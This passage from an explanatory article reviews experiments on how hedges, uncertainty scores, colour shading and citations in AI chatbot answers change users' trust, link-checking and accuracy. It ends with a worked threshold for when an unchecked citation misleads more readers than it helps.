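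In the medical experiment, by contrast, people agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. Those answers continued with an explanation and links, which may have outweighed the hedge. Agreement also includes cases where someone doubted the answer, checked it and found it was right.

A developer can also show uncertainty as numbers or colours. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted the medical experiment for 192 participants, with answers from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each reasoning step, and one saw doubtful words shaded red.

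| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. The shading increased agreement, apparently for wrong answers as well as right ones. One possible reason is that most words had little or no shading, which made the answer look reliable.

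The scores for each step had a different drawback, which was that people who saw them clicked links much less often and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on the model's own estimate of its reliability instead of an outside source. A plain "I'm not sure" gives them less information to judge the answer by, which may be why it encouraged more searching.

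Microsoft recommends first-person hedges to designers as one way to reduce overreliance, citing Kim and colleagues. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users. The later experiments support that warning.

### References raise trust even when they are irrelevant

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. When the researchers replaced one working reference with a broken or irrelevant link, trust was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The other references were still valid, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when every source is bad.

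Colour highlighting, by contrast, lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. It lowered trust more when it marked only doubtful claims than when it also marked well-supported ones. These changes in trust don't show whether people became better at spotting errors.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how entirely irrelevant citations affect trust. They had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants saw links from a web search for the answer's text, and others saw links from earlier participants' questions.

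Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. In the statistical analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, so relevance mattered, but even random citations seem to have raised trust a little. The evidence for that small gain is weak because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

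In both experiments, the researchers added or removed citations without changing the answer, so any gain in trust did not come from greater accuracy. A model that follows a citation rule could produce the same gain in trust for a wrong filing deadline by linking to an unrelated statute.

### How often readers open the source

The rates below come from experiments, and the definition of a check varies a good deal.

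| Experiment | What counted as a check | Share of answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a link | 31–35% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, no uncertainty shown | Clicking a link | 56% |

The lowest rate also comes from the most generous measure of checking, since seeing a web address isn't the same as reading the page. Participants in that experiment only had to rate answers to their own questions, while those in the two medical experiments had to give an answer themselves. This may explain why the medical participants checked more, and it suggests that casual users may check less than either group.

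People also overstate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had relied on reading the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only about half that many. Some may have counted reading the list of links, and one participant described accepting an answer when a link's title agreed with it. A developer who surveys users about whether they read the sources would therefore overestimate how often they do.

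More citations may encourage checking. Ding and colleagues found that 58% of the people who saw five citations checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of this difference may be accidental, because people who see five citations have more chances to move the mouse over one without meaning to.

### What happens after they open it

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Checking may have revealed problems, but people may also have checked because they already doubted the answer. Those who checked a random citation didn't trust later answers less, so they may not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant, or may not have blamed the chatbot.

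In a small pilot reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people trivia answers with a button that opened the source. Some sources supported the answer and others were unrelated. Participants opened 70% of the sources when the answer began "I'm not sure..." and 30% when it didn't. When they opened the source, they accepted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of the answers it was unrelated to.

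This is encouraging for citation rules, but six people are too few to be conclusive. The published figures also look odd when combined. They imply that when participants hadn't opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it matched, even though they couldn't yet have known which sources matched.

Opening a bad source can also make people reject a correct answer, such as a correct filing deadline. Half the answers in the pilot were right, but participants accepted only 16% of those with an unrelated source, so they must have rejected many right ones. Rejecting them was reasonable because the source gave no evidence for the answer.

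### The dispute over unchecked citations

Supporters of citation rules argue that a citation shows readers where to check a claim, while without one they have to search from scratch. The pilot supports this, since people who opened the source mostly rejected answers it didn't back up.

Critics reply that most readers never check the sources. Li and Aral describe the effect of references as a "veneer of rigor" that creates trust even when the references are bad. An unchecked citation makes a claim more convincing without making it more likely to be true. The medical experiment also gives critics some support. Every answer came with links, yet people who saw no hedges still agreed with two thirds of the wrong answers.

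Much depends on how many readers open the source and compare it with the claim before acting on it. Suppose a share A of readers would accept a certain wrong answer if it had no citation. Adding a citation that doesn't support the answer raises acceptance by a among those who don't open it, while a share B of those who do open it still accept the answer. The citation then reduces the total number of people misled only if the share who open it is greater than

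a / (A − B + a)

Suppose 60% of readers believe a wrong answer that has no citation, 65% believe it when it has a citation they don't open, and 20% believe it after opening the source. The citation then reduces belief overall only if more than 5/45 of readers, or about 11%, open the source. If readers who open it only glance at the title, 50% of them might still believe the answer, and the threshold rises to 5/15, or 33%. The threshold also rises if the people who open sources are mostly sceptics who would have rejected the answer anyway, because the citation then changes fewer minds.

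These numbers are hypothetical, but the measured rates of checking, from 10% to 56%, fall on both sides of both thresholds. The size of a is also unknown, because the two large citation experiments measured trust ratings, not how many people accepted wrong answers. Researchers could measure it by showing people wrong answers with no citation, a supporting citation or an unrelated one, and recording whether they open the citation and what they finally believe.

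The same citation rule can therefore help in one product and do harm in another. A law firm that requires its staff to read every cited statute gets the benefit that the rule's supporters describe. In a consumer app where people want a quick answer on a phone, a link to the wrong statute may mainly make them more likely to believe a wrong answer, such as that they have three years to sue.
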